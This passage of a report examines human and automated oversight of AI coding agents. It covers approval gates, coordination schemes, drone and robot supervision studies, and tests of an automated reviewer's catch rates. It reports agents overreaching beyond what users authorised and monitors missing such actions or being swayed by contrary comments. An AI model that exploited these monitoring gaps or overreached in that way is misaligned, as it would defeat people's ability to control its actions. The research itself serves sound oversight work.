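For this check, a request records the version of everything it relies on, such as version 41 of the customer table. Just before the action runs, the gate compares these versions with the current ones, and the approval lapses if any has changed. In the example, the database change creates version 42 of the table. The gate then stops the deployment, and the invoicing agent can rewrite its code for the new columns. *Faramesh* already evaluates each action again after approval, so the comparison could be made then.

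Lapsed approvals waste reviews, and the waste grows with the backlog. Suppose again that the reviewer can handle 30 requests an hour, 24 arrive, and something each request relies on changes once an hour on average. With a backlog of about seven, a request waits 14 minutes for a decision, and 21% of requests are out of date by then. She completes just under 24 useful reviews an hour, fewer than the number of requests that arrive. If outdated requests rejoin the queue, the wait grows, more requests go out of date, and she falls further behind. Also checking versions before she opens a request prevents most of this, because outdated requests go back to the agent without taking up her time.

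The version check also requires a complete list of what a request relies on, and software can't easily compile one. *S-Bus* (2026) describes a system that uses agents' network traffic to reconstruct what they have read. Lyu and colleagues report that 74% of reads in one test didn't appear in that traffic. If the invoicing agent's request doesn't list the customer table, the gate will let the deployment through.

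### Tests of locks, restarts and repairs

Agents can easily conflict when they don't coordinate. In all 20 trials of a small test in *S-Bus*, four agents wrote to the same shared entry and some of their work disappeared without warning.

Lyu and colleagues compared several remedies in ten situations, five in simulated office work and five in repairing live services. They took tasks from existing test collections and wrote a conflicting second task for each. Two agents then worked on each pair ten times under each approach.

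| Approach | Speed compared with one agent at a time | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | about 1.5 times | 13% of trials correct |
| Locks | 1.04 times | 0.81 deadlocks per trial |
| Restart after a conflict | 0.93 times | 0.95 restarts per trial, 1.83 times the model usage |
| CoAgent | 1.4 times | correctness about 5% lower, 1.15 times the model usage |

Locks did badly because agents read widely when they start, so each soon holds a lock on something another needs to change. Restarting wastes all of an agent's work so far, including the parts the conflict didn't affect.

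CoAgent, the researchers' own system, ranks the agents at the start. When a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked one has read, the software notifies the lower-ranked agent, which decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected steps. With the trial copy, the agent corrected the software version and kept everything else. If changes happen in the wrong order, the software reverses them with undo steps prepared in advance. Actions that can't be undone, such as payments and emails, must wait until all higher-ranked agents have finished.

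Lyu and colleagues chose tasks that clash, so the 13% is not an estimate of how agents do in ordinary work, and locks and restarts might do better with fewer conflicts. They also tested only two agents at a time, and CoAgent might do worse with more.

The agents in these tests didn't need human approval. Requiring it would create a new problem, because an agent could repair its plan after a reviewer had approved it. The reviewer would have to approve the repaired action too, or decide beforehand which repairs are acceptable. Researchers have tested little of this with human reviewers, so it is unclear how often people notice that two requests clash, or how much a warning would help.

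### Putting dependent changes in order

The company could have avoided the broken invoices by splitting the database change in two. The database agent would first add the new columns and keep the old one. It would remove the old column only after the invoicing agent had deployed code that reads the new columns.

A dependency graph records this order, with an arrow from each action to those that must wait for it. The gate can then show the reviewer all three actions together and run each when the one before it is done. Yang and colleagues report that CodeR, a system of coding agents, solved 22% of its test problems with such a graph and 10% without it. But someone has to know the dependencies, and a slow review of the first action delays the other two. A reviewer who ranks requests by the c-mu rule should therefore count the losses from delaying all three actions when ranking the first.

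A merge queue can catch dependencies that nobody has written down. It lines up approved changes and tests each one together with all the changes ahead of it. If the original database change is ahead of the invoicing code, the tests use the new columns, the invoicing code fails, and the queue rejects it. This works only if database changes go through the same queue and at least one test creates an invoice.

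The main drawback is delay: if the tests take ten minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, it can handle six an hour. It can test several at once on the assumption that those ahead will pass, but when one fails, it has to repeat the tests for every change behind the failed one. If each change has a 95% chance of passing, ten in a row pass only 60% of the time.

CAID, another system that Yang and colleagues cite, gives each coding agent its own copy of the files and checks the changes when it merges them. It scored 63.3%, compared with 55.5% when the agents shared one copy and 57.2% for a single agent. So in that test, adding agents helped only when each had its own copy. Separate copies are less useful for live systems. An agent can test a table change on a copy of the database, but customers keep placing orders in the real one, and there is no simple way to merge the two.

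### One decision for many requests

After the invoices fail, ten agents that need them might each ask to restore the old column. One approval is enough, and the gate can reject or close the other nine requests. Whether an approved duplicate does harm depends on the action. Lyu and colleagues distinguish actions that set a value, which are harmless to repeat, from actions that add something. Restoring the column a second time has no further effect, but customers are billed twice if the same invoices are sent again.

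The gate can also group requests that aren't duplicates but raise the same question, such as the forty requests for a backup account after the login failure. If one careful four-minute decision covers all forty, the queue is back to normal after about 20 minutes instead of 6.7 hours.

Grouping similar requests into one decision makes mistakes rarer but larger. If the reviewer wrongly approves 5% of such requests, reviewing forty separately leads to two wrong approvals on average. A single decision for all forty has a 95% chance of causing none and a 5% chance of causing forty. A group may also include a request for more access than the rest. Software should therefore group only requests with the same action, target and permissions, and show any exceptions separately.

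Showing conflicting requests on one screen also helps reviewers. An engineer who saw the column change next to the invoicing code would be much more likely to notice the clash than two reviewers who each saw only one of the requests. But the gate first has to detect that the two requests are related, and the engineer has to understand both the database and the invoicing code.

### Harm that no single request causes

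Suppose the database agent later asks to send an analytics firm a list of purchases with customer numbers but no names. The invoicing agent asks to send the same firm customers' names and customer numbers so that the firm can print invoices. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together they let the firm see who bought what. Nothing breaks, and the result is the same in either order, so locks, version checks and merge queues would miss the problem.

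The gate could keep a record of what each outside firm has received and compare every new request with the total. A similar running total would catch ten agents that each spend $900 when the limit is $1,000 per purchase. But someone has to foresee a harm to write a rule that prevents it. Reviewers can't check every combination, because fifty pending requests form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, and a harmful combination may include an action from months ago.

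If the two agents belonged to different companies, perhaps no reviewer would see both requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures between organisations can fall outside any one organisation's controls. It also warns that groups of agents may acquire capabilities that no single agent has and nobody authorised.

### How drone traffic services resolve overlaps

Drone traffic management offers the most developed precedent for finding such clashes in advance. In strategic deconfliction, operators share their flight plans before take-off so that software can find overlaps. Each plan describes the space the drone may occupy and when, known as a four-dimensional volume.

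*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) requires drone operators to request authorisation for each flight from a service provider, which accepts the request only if the flight doesn't overlap in space and time with one it already knows about. Special operations, such as police and rescue flights, have priority, and the provider handles requests of equal priority in order of arrival. If it can't accept a plan, it may suggest another. The operator must also ask the provider to activate the authorisation just before take-off. The provider keeps checking authorisations against new restrictions and crewed aircraft, and can change or withdraw them even during a flight.

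In the United States, drone operators adjust their own plans when a service reports a conflict, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) presentation *Listening Session Industry*. They can sometimes agree to share an overlapping volume of airspace without replanning, as NASA's *Strategic Deconfliction Performance TCL4* describes. The final US rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight was still under review in early December 2026, according to Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

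Two delivery companies, Flytrex and Wing, already use such a system in the Dallas area. Flytrex reports about 8,000 deliveries in overlapping airspace in January and February 2026 with no conflicts (McNabb, 2026, *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*). This is a company's account of its own system, and it doesn't include how many flights had to be delayed or moved. Even if the account is accurate, zero conflicts in 8,000 independent flights would be compatible with a true conflict rate of up to about one in 2,700.

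It is also unclear how much of the work in Dallas has been automatic. Flytrex describes automatic adjustments without manual coordination between the companies. But CNA's *Enabling UTM Airspace Equity Using an Agent-Based Model* (2025), a report for the FAA, says operators there resolved conflicts manually, case by case. The report predates the 2026 flights, which may explain the difference.

CNA also tested ways of settling overlaps. Its four priority levels run from package delivery to emergencies, and flights with higher priority were more likely to get a place in the schedule. Operators declare their own priority level, so they too have a reason to exaggerate. Choosing flights by lottery instead of by filing time reduced delays and conflicts overall, as did dividing a flight's reserved airspace into segments. CNA says both methods need testing in other scenarios.

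Automatic checks can also run out of time. In *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025), a simulated airspace restriction forced 40 flights to replan. Each check restarted, up to five times, if the shared record of flights changed before it finished. When all 40 requests arrived within 30 seconds, the slowest checks took nearly 30 seconds. A drone already in the air had 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted. The same feedback occurs with lapsed approvals, but here no human reviewers were involved. Jessen also found that handling requests in order of arrival favours operators with faster connections to the shared record.

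### What carries over to software agents

An approval gate can copy much of this procedure. Agents could file their planned actions early, and software could compare them before a reviewer sees them. The equivalent of the separate activation step would be a version check just before an action runs, and the equivalent of withdrawing an authorisation would be letting an approval lapse. Just as a drone may deviate from its plan only within set limits, a reviewer could approve a range of repairs and require a new request for anything outside it.

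The comparison is much harder for software. Drones share one airspace, so geometry shows whether two flights overlap. The customer table and the invoicing code share no such space, and the only sign of the conflict may be a column name inside a query. CoAgent instead requires every tool to declare what it reads and changes. The gate will flag many harmless pairs if the declarations cover whole tables, while declaring single columns means someone has to keep far more declarations accurate.

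Software conflicts can also last much longer than airspace conflicts. A ten-minute delay can resolve an overlap between two flights because each needs its airspace only until it lands, but the invoicing code needs the old column for as long as it runs, which could be years. The gate therefore has to check a database change against all the code already in use, as well as against other pending requests.

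Drones also have protection if planning fails. *Intent-First Aerial V2V for Tactical Coordination and Separation* (2026) describes strategic deconfliction as the first of three layers, followed by keeping drones apart in flight and, as a last resort, collision avoidance on board. Software has tests, monitoring and undo steps. Undo steps can restore a deleted column if someone kept a copy, but none of these protections can take back customer data that has already reached another company.

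## Experiments with people supervising several robots

Robotics researchers were asking how many machines one person could supervise long before anyone had several coding agents. Their main measure is fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep working productively. It is easy to calculate from two averages, but experiments with people suggest that the result is often too high.

### Neglect time and interaction time

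A robot searching a building does well for a while after its operator gives it directions, then drifts off course or gets stuck. Neglect time is the average time an unattended robot works before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working well again.

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), start from the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up:

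share = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If each robot takes a tenth of her time, she can operate ten. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the share, which gives

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With a neglect time of 20 minutes and an interaction time of 2 minutes, fan-out is 11. Fan-out is the same quantity as the saturation point in queueing theory.

The "plus one" is the robot that the operator is dealing with while the other ten run. Whether that robot keeps working depends on the machine. A car keeps moving while its driver steers, but a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. A coding agent that stops for approval also does no work while a person reviews its request.

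Neglect time also depends on factors other than the machine's capability. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach an obstacle, so slowing it down raises its neglect time but doesn't help it get more done. Approval rules have a similar effect for AI agents. If a company raises its escalation threshold so that agents work for 40 minutes between requests instead of 20, fan-out rises from 11 to 21, although neither the agents nor the reviewer has improved.

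### Races with 18 robots

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Most of the work in an interaction happens in the operator's head, where they couldn't time it directly, so they gave each participant 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and measured how many were active on average.

Some of the first participants collected their payment without trying very hard. Olsen and Wood then held races in which eight people in the same room competed for cash prizes. The participants used three types of robot with identical controls. The simplest type stopped at any obstacle, the second bounced off and kept trying, and the third planned a path around any obstacles its sensors could detect.

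| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacle density | Fan-out, 22% obstacle density |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.94 | 3.36 |
| Plans a path | 5.11 | 9.09 |

Fan-out varied about sixfold depending on the robot and the maze, even though the controls stayed the same. Any estimate of how many agents a person can supervise should therefore include which agents and tasks it applies to.

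To check the formula, Olsen and Wood divided the average time a robot stayed active after a command by the measured fan-out. If the formula is right, the result should depend on the controls and not on the robot. The results for the three types of robot in the harder maze were 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88, and the differences were not statistically significant. When they made the controls worse by using a smaller display that required scrolling, the result rose by 25% to 46%. This supports the formula only indirectly, because nobody measured interaction time.

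The formula worked less well when Olsen and Wood changed the robots' speed. With slow bouncing robots, fan-out was 4.44 and the calculated effort per interaction was 3.51. With the fastest ones, fan-out was 1.62 and the effort was 2.53. They think people spend more time checking on robots and switching between them when more of them are active. If the engineer's two-minute reviews grew by the same proportion, to 2.8 minutes, her fan-out would be about 8 instead of 11. But the robots' speed also changed, so this isn't a clean test of what happens when someone supervises more of them.

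Olsen and Wood had first tried to measure neglect time by placing a robot at random and waiting for it to stop. The figures were too high because participants often stepped in before a robot got stuck. They could see a dead end coming, or they didn't trust the robot to get around it. An engineer who interrupts a coding agent because she dislikes where it is heading does the same thing, and a log of approval requests wouldn't show the interruption.

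### Predicting a team's performance from one robot

A company would like to know how many agents an engineer can supervise before assigning them to her. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues tried to predict the performance of robot teams from measurements of how people handled individual robots.

In the first experiment, 40 students guided simulated robots through mazes. The software regularly took a robot away from its operator for 5 to 60 seconds and gave the operator arithmetic problems or a second robot instead. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot that followed a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity, while robots that needed a joystick or a new instruction at each junction had dropped to zero or close to it. Eight people then repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned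 building and played Tetris in between. The robot with waypoints again coped better with neglect, but its advantage was less clear because its estimate of its own position was sometimes wrong.

Crandall and colleagues used measurements from 13 people to predict how long a team of three robots would need to collect nine goals. Another 24 people then supervised such teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes, but in complex ones, teams whose robots needed frequent instructions finished much sooner than predicted. The participants had parked their robots in different parts of the maze, waited for a goal to appear near one of them, and ignored the others. This worked because any robot could collect any goal, whereas the prediction assumed that each robot had its own job.

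The predicted ranking of the teams was almost the same as the real one. Tests with a single agent may therefore help a company choose between two ways of setting up its agents, even if they wrongly estimate how many agents one person can supervise. The parked robots also show that people with too many machines cope by abandoning some. That was a good strategy in the maze, but when someone abandons a coding agent, there may be no other agent working on its task.

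Crandall and colleagues also give a test for teams made up of different kinds of robots: each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Suppose four agents each need a two-minute review after every 20 minutes of work, and a fifth needs one 25-minute review a day. Together, the reviews take up about 42% of the engineer's day. But the team fails the test, because the fifth agent's review takes 25 minutes and the other four can run for only 20. Whether this matters depends on how much is lost when four agents are idle for a few minutes once a day.

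### Drones that nobody noticed

The original formula assumes that the operator notices at once when a machine needs her. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, examined what happens when she doesn't. Their 12 participants, most of whom had military or piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each participant did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a new plan and one with 13.

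The drones waited for three reasons. On average, a drone waited 81.5 seconds while the participant worked on its problem, 35.0 seconds while the participant finished with another drone, and 263.7 seconds when the participant hadn't realised it needed help. For example, some participants forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling, or let a drone fly into a dangerous area without redirecting it.

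Cummings and Mitchell count the first delay as part of interaction time and add the other two to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + time in the queue + time unnoticed) + 1

If each agent in the example with 20 and 2 minutes also waits one minute in the queue and three minutes for the supervisor to notice its problem, fan-out falls from 11 to 4.3. In the drone experiment, including waiting time lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Waiting for the operator to notice a problem made up 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

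More help from the software did not always reduce the waiting. One version looked ahead for busy periods and suggested schedule changes, but participants became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Another version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Its predicted capacity needed the smallest correction, but accounting for unnoticed problems still reduced it by 36%.

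These percentages are weak evidence about how many machines a person can supervise. Only three people used each version of the software, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. Every participant supervised four drones, so the experiment couldn't show whether performance declined at the predicted number. The software also recorded a problem as unnoticed whenever a drone needed help and the participant was doing nothing, even if the participant had seen the problem and was thinking about it.

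The corrected formula is also flawed, because it counts the time an agent spends waiting as time the operator spends working. In the earlier machine-repair example, ten agents each spent about 3.5 minutes in the queue per request, which gives a corrected fan-out of 4.6. Yet going from five agents to ten raised the average number at work from 4.4 to 7.9, so the additional agents helped considerably. The corrected fan-out is useful as a warning about delays, but not as a limit on how many agents to run.

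Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the machine-repair example, eight agents keep the reviewer busy 66% of the time and nine keep her busy 73%. A company that accepted the 70% limit would therefore give her eight agents instead of eleven.

The finding about unnoticed problems matters more than the exact correction. A person can have free time and still leave machines waiting, which a utilisation figure wouldn't show. An approval gate helps somewhat, because an agent that stops and asks appears in a list. But the engineer may be busy with her own code and not look at the list, and an agent that goes wrong without asking doesn't appear in it.

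### One request at a time or all of them

Olsen and Goodrich describe a trade-off in deciding which robot gets help next. An operator who sees all the robots and chooses among them has to work harder as their number grows. Software can save her that effort, but it may choose badly. For example, software that always picks the robot making the least progress will keep sending her to one with a broken wheel.

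Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University compared these approaches in two experiments. Participants searched a simulated building for victims by watching the robots' cameras, and marked each victim on a map. When a robot broke down, they also had to steer it out of trouble.

In the first of two experiments in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, 30 people supervised six robots in three 15-minute sessions. One session had no alarms, one had a list of all robots in trouble, and one showed only the robot that had been in trouble longest and kept showing it until the participant dealt with it. Participants reached victims sooner with the full list than with single alarms (total delays were 1,303 and 1,548 seconds), even though all breakdowns were equally hard to fix and so the order shouldn't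 have mattered. They found about the same number of victims either way.

In the second experiment, the software had a better rule for choosing requests. Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, used breakdowns that took different lengths of time to fix, such as a stuck robot, a frozen camera or a robot that had vanished from the map. Ten people first tried the repairs so that the researchers could rank the repairs by length. Thirty participants then supervised eight robots, and their main task was still to find victims. They worked under three conditions: a full list of requests, single requests in order of arrival, and single requests with the shortest repair first.

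| | Full list | Single requests, shortest first | Single requests, order of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims on camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| Wrong or duplicate marks | 1.13 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Time from selecting a robot to marking a victim (total) | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

Participants fixed significantly more breakdowns when they saw the full list of requests than when they saw one request at a time in order of arrival, and about as many as when they saw one at a time with the shortest repair first. Again, the number of victims found did not differ.

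Participants did find single requests less frustrating, and they overlooked fewer victims, 11 instead of 15. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people who don't have to choose a robot have more attention left for the cameras. The robots travelled slightly farther when participants had the full list (321 metres compared with 293), which may have brought more victims into view, but that difference was not statistically significant and is too small to explain the gap in missed victims.

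The researchers interpreted the second experiment in two ways. In 2012, Chien and colleagues concluded that software can schedule an operator's attention effectively, because taking the shortest repair first never gave the worst result on any measure. Lewis and colleagues later concluded that the two experiments had failed to confirm this. The later conclusion is more convincing. Queueing theory predicts that shortest-first should fix the most breakdowns unless people already choose that order themselves, but here it fixed slightly fewer than people did when they chose freely. When participants saw single requests, shortest-first led to 8% more repairs than order of arrival, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

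The result may have been disappointing because the software sent people back and forth between distant robots, so that they had to get their bearings each time. To check this, Lewis, Chien and colleagues measured the distance between each robot a participant selected and the next (*Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, 2014). In the second experiment, the average distance was nearly the same under all three conditions, so distance is probably not the explanation. People may switch more easily to a task they have chosen, but the experiments didn't test this separately.

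In *Effects of Unreliable Automation in Scheduling Operator Attention for Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lewis and colleagues (2012) again compared a full list with single requests, this time using automation that made mistakes. In *Attention Allocation for Human Multi-Robot Control*, Chien, Lin and colleagues (2018) used a statistical model to infer people's goals at each moment from their behaviour. They found fundamental differences between the ways of presenting requests and between levels of reliability. Counting only the victims found can hide these differences.

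These results suggest that an approval screen should recommend one request while keeping the others visible. The reviewer could then follow the recommendation by default, or handle two related requests together. Neither experiment tested this combination, so this is only a reasonable guess.

### How far the results apply to AI agents

The biggest difference between robots and AI agents is how soon a mistake becomes visible. A robot that gets bad directions soon stops or goes the wrong way, and the operator can see this on the map. If an engineer wrongly approves an AI agent's database command, the command may run without an error message while the agent moves on to its next step.

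This makes fan-out a risky target for approvals, because it counts machines at work without measuring whether they should be working. With 20 minutes between requests, ten-second approvals would raise the engineer's fan-out to 121. A useful measure for approval gates would have to count only the agents she can supervise while still catching an acceptable share of harmful actions.

Agents' requests also vary more than the robots' breakdowns did. The second scheduling experiment had four kinds of breakdown, and a short trial was enough to rank them by repair time. Approval requests are harder to rank, because a one-line command may take ten seconds or half an hour to judge. Software that puts the shortest review first would have to rely on rough estimates of review time, and it would tend to favour requests that only look simple.

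Regaining the context of a task probably also takes longer with agents than with robots. A robot operator could learn much of what was needed from a camera image and a map, while an engineer supervising agents may have to read dozens of earlier steps. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context probably limits fan-out more than any other part of the interaction, however capable the robots are.

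The robot experiments could be too pessimistic because most participants in the scheduling and maze experiments were new to the robots, whereas an engineer usually knows her own code. But sessions in the drone and scheduling experiments lasted 15 to 30 minutes, so they didn't test what happens to someone who reviews requests all day.

The findings about how people behaved are likely to apply to overseeing AI systems better than the numerical results. Participants overlooked robots that needed help, got absorbed in one problem, and ignored some robots when they had too many. Nothing about software agents makes these habits less likely. But the experiments mostly measured how quickly people helped a robot, and seldom whether they made the right decision. Even in the drone experiment, where participants had 30 seconds to veto a shot, Cummings and Mitchell measured how long the drones waited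 and did not report whether people vetoed the right shots.

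## Experiments with people approving the actions of AI agents

Anthropic tested on a large scale whether people decide approval requests correctly. It published the study in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a study environment and answer approval requests as they worked. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

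The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked 6 that it allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

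If every command had needed approval from both the software and a tester, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Having a person answer every request would therefore have added 0.6 percentage points to what the software stopped alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to catch too, which reduces how much a second check adds.

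### Stakes, false alarms and single agents

Anthropic makes the product that performed best, so the details of the test matter. The testers were working with code that wasn't their own, so they had less to lose than an engineer protecting her company's customer table and knew less about what a command might break. Both would make them worse reviewers than she is. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, and agents' real mistakes are often harder to spot than a clearly dangerous command.

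Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of harmless requests the testers refused, or the number the automated reviewer would have blocked in the same sessions. A reviewer who refuses everything catches every dangerous command, so the catch rates of 13.6% and 89% aren't enough to compare the two. In Anthropic's earlier test, the automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which suggests that its catch rate doesn't come from blocking nearly everything.

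Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the study can't show whether everyone catches about one in seven dangerous commands or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. In the second case, a company could look for the careful people and give them the riskiest requests.

The study measured how people review a long series of requests, not how they review when overloaded. No participant had to supervise several agents at once, clear a backlog, or switch between many unfinished tasks. Overload would probably make people review less well, but the study can't show by how much.

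Even so, an engineer would have to be more than six times as good as the average tester to match the automated reviewer on these commands. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about the security of AI agents, accepted the day after the announcement that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to confirm actions. But he pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims.

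That 11% matters more if companies respond to auto mode by running more agents. In the study, people let through 910 dangerous commands and the software let through 116. If a company switched to auto mode and then ran about eight times as many agents, as many dangerous commands would get through as before.

### Fatigue or learned trust

The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed the same.

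Even a well-rested person might read commands less closely after a run of harmless ones, though this looks like fatigue. Suppose a tester starts out as if she had already seen 20 commands, one of them dangerous. After 50 harmless commands, her estimate of the risk falls from one in 20 to one in 70, which gives her good reason to read the next command less closely. Even if her estimate is accurate, she will still miss the rare dangerous command.

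The fall could also be partly due to differences in which testers were still working. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Testers who click through requests quickly are likely to get through more of them, so there may have been more of these testers in the group with 50 or more requests. Anthropic doesn't say in its article how the vendor chose when to show the dangerous command. Choosing the moment at random would help, but it wouldn't fully solve the problem if some sessions ended before the command was due.

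An experiment could test whether reviewers refuse fewer requests over time because they are tired or because they have learned to trust the agent. A fifteen-minute break should restore the refusal rate if they are tired, but should do little if they have learned to trust the agent. Showing them a dangerous command early on and telling them about it should lower their trust without giving them any rest. A company could help tired reviewers with breaks and fewer requests, but reviewers who have learned to trust the agent may need occasional planted requests to remind them that some are dangerous.

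Neither explanation accounts for the low early rate of 17%, which is already below the 20% that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer.

### How the automated reviewer decides

According to Anthropic, auto mode lets the agent act without a check when it reads or searches files, makes edits inside the project, or does something the user has specifically allowed. Auto mode suspends permissions so broad that they would let almost any command skip the check. A second AI model checks everything else, including shell commands, requests to websites and changes outside the project.

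This model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or what the agent has read, because the agent could argue for a bad action and a web page could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the model missed more overreaching actions. It missed the fewest when it received only the actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

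The check has two stages. The model first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. If it flags an action, it looks at the same information again and reasons through the decision. Of 10,000 ordinary actions, the first stage flagged about 850 and the second cleared all but about 40 of those. However, the second stage also clears some dangerous actions. It raised the share of real overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, and the share of artificial attempts to send private data out of the company that got through from 1.8% to 5.7%. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true figure could be between about 9% and 30%.

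The automated reviewer has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its records, a user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The reviewer would block this because the job might belong to someone else.

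When an agent's action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program stops if the agent is running where it can't ask a person. The lack of a reviewer therefore halts the work but doesn't let the action through.

When an agent gives part of its task to another agent, auto mode checks the assignment before the second agent starts. Otherwise the second agent's instructions would look as if they came from the user. Auto mode also checks what the second agent did before its results go back, but this check only adds a warning.

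People still make some decisions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists actions that Claude Code doesn't approve automatically in any mode, such as commands it recognises as deleting critical folders, and tools that the user has set a rule to ask about. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Why one test found 81% of overreaching actions missed

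BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test. It is probably the 2026 test by Ji and colleagues that Wu, Chen and colleagues cite in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which used requests with unclear targets and scope. In the test BestHub describes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 253 actions in auto mode. Another Claude model classified 142 of them as overreaching, and people checked its answers. Auto mode blocked 27 of these and missed 115 (81%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (20%).

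Much of the gap between the 81% miss rate and Anthropic's figures comes from what each test counts. Only 160 of the 253 actions went to the automated reviewer. BestHub gives a miss rate of 70.3% for these, which works out to 64 of 91 overreaching actions. The other 51 misses, 44% of the total, were actions that auto mode allows without a check, such as edits inside the project, so they did not result from the AI model's judgement. How much harm they did depends on whether anyone later reads the changes and can reverse them.

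The remaining 70% is far above 11% or 17%, probably mostly because the cases were harder. The 1,053 testers saw clearly dangerous commands and the 52 actions came from real sessions, whereas the stress test deliberately put things the agent was allowed to change next to similar things it wasn't. Anthropic says that in most of the misses it examined, the automated reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. Vague requests make this mistake easier to make. Anthropic has since changed auto mode, so the test may also have used an older version.

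People find such cases hard too. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether agents had been authorised to make 106 changes in invented office tasks. They answered "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings. Only 78 changes got a clear majority for yes or no, and on 72 of those the majority agreed with the researchers' answer key. The other 28 changes, about a quarter, had no settled human answer for an automated reviewer to match.

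The volunteers were better at noticing that something was unclear. They agreed that the agent should ask for clarification in 10 of the 13 tasks that the researchers had made ambiguous, and that it didn't need to in 40 of 48 others. The group was very small, but the results suggest that an agent with a vague task should ask whoever assigned it what they meant, since a reviewer who doesn't know either can only guess.

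### Shared weaknesses of agents and automated reviewers

When Anthropic introduced auto mode, the automated reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so one Claude model was judging another. If both misinterpret a vague instruction in the same way, the reviewer will approve the agent's mistake. Using another company's model as the reviewer might reduce this risk, but none of the tests described here compared the two arrangements.

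AI judges can also give too much weight to other opinions. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent has completed its task. Claude Opus 4.7 reversed 36% to 48% of its correct verdicts, depending on the set of tasks, after a comment contradicted them. Even a hesitant comment from someone who admitted to only skimming the work could change verdicts. These models were judging finished tasks rather than approving actions, but the result supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the agent's explanations.

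Withholding explanations doesn't help when the command itself contains too little information. Wu and colleagues give the example of a routine clean-up command that deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" in its own file. Like an automated reviewer, a person who reads the command on an approval screen can't tell from the command alone which files it will delete.

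Wu and colleagues built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives an AI model a short report of what happened. Caper keeps the result if the model approves it, and otherwise restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 tasks in which a reasonable request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. In 102 further tasks, where the harm was hidden inside a tool, it occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Caper blocked only 1% of harmless versions of the same tasks.

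Auto mode was one of the six systems, but it ran with an OpenAI model as its reviewer and another company's model as the agent, so its result doesn't measure the product that Anthropic ships. Wu and colleagues also built the second set of tasks themselves to test the weakness that Caper addresses. Caper can only undo what happens inside the copy, so it can't try out a payment or an email and then take it back. Still, a report of what a command did could help a human reviewer decide faster and better, and an approval screen could easily include one.

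### Attacks designed to fool the agent

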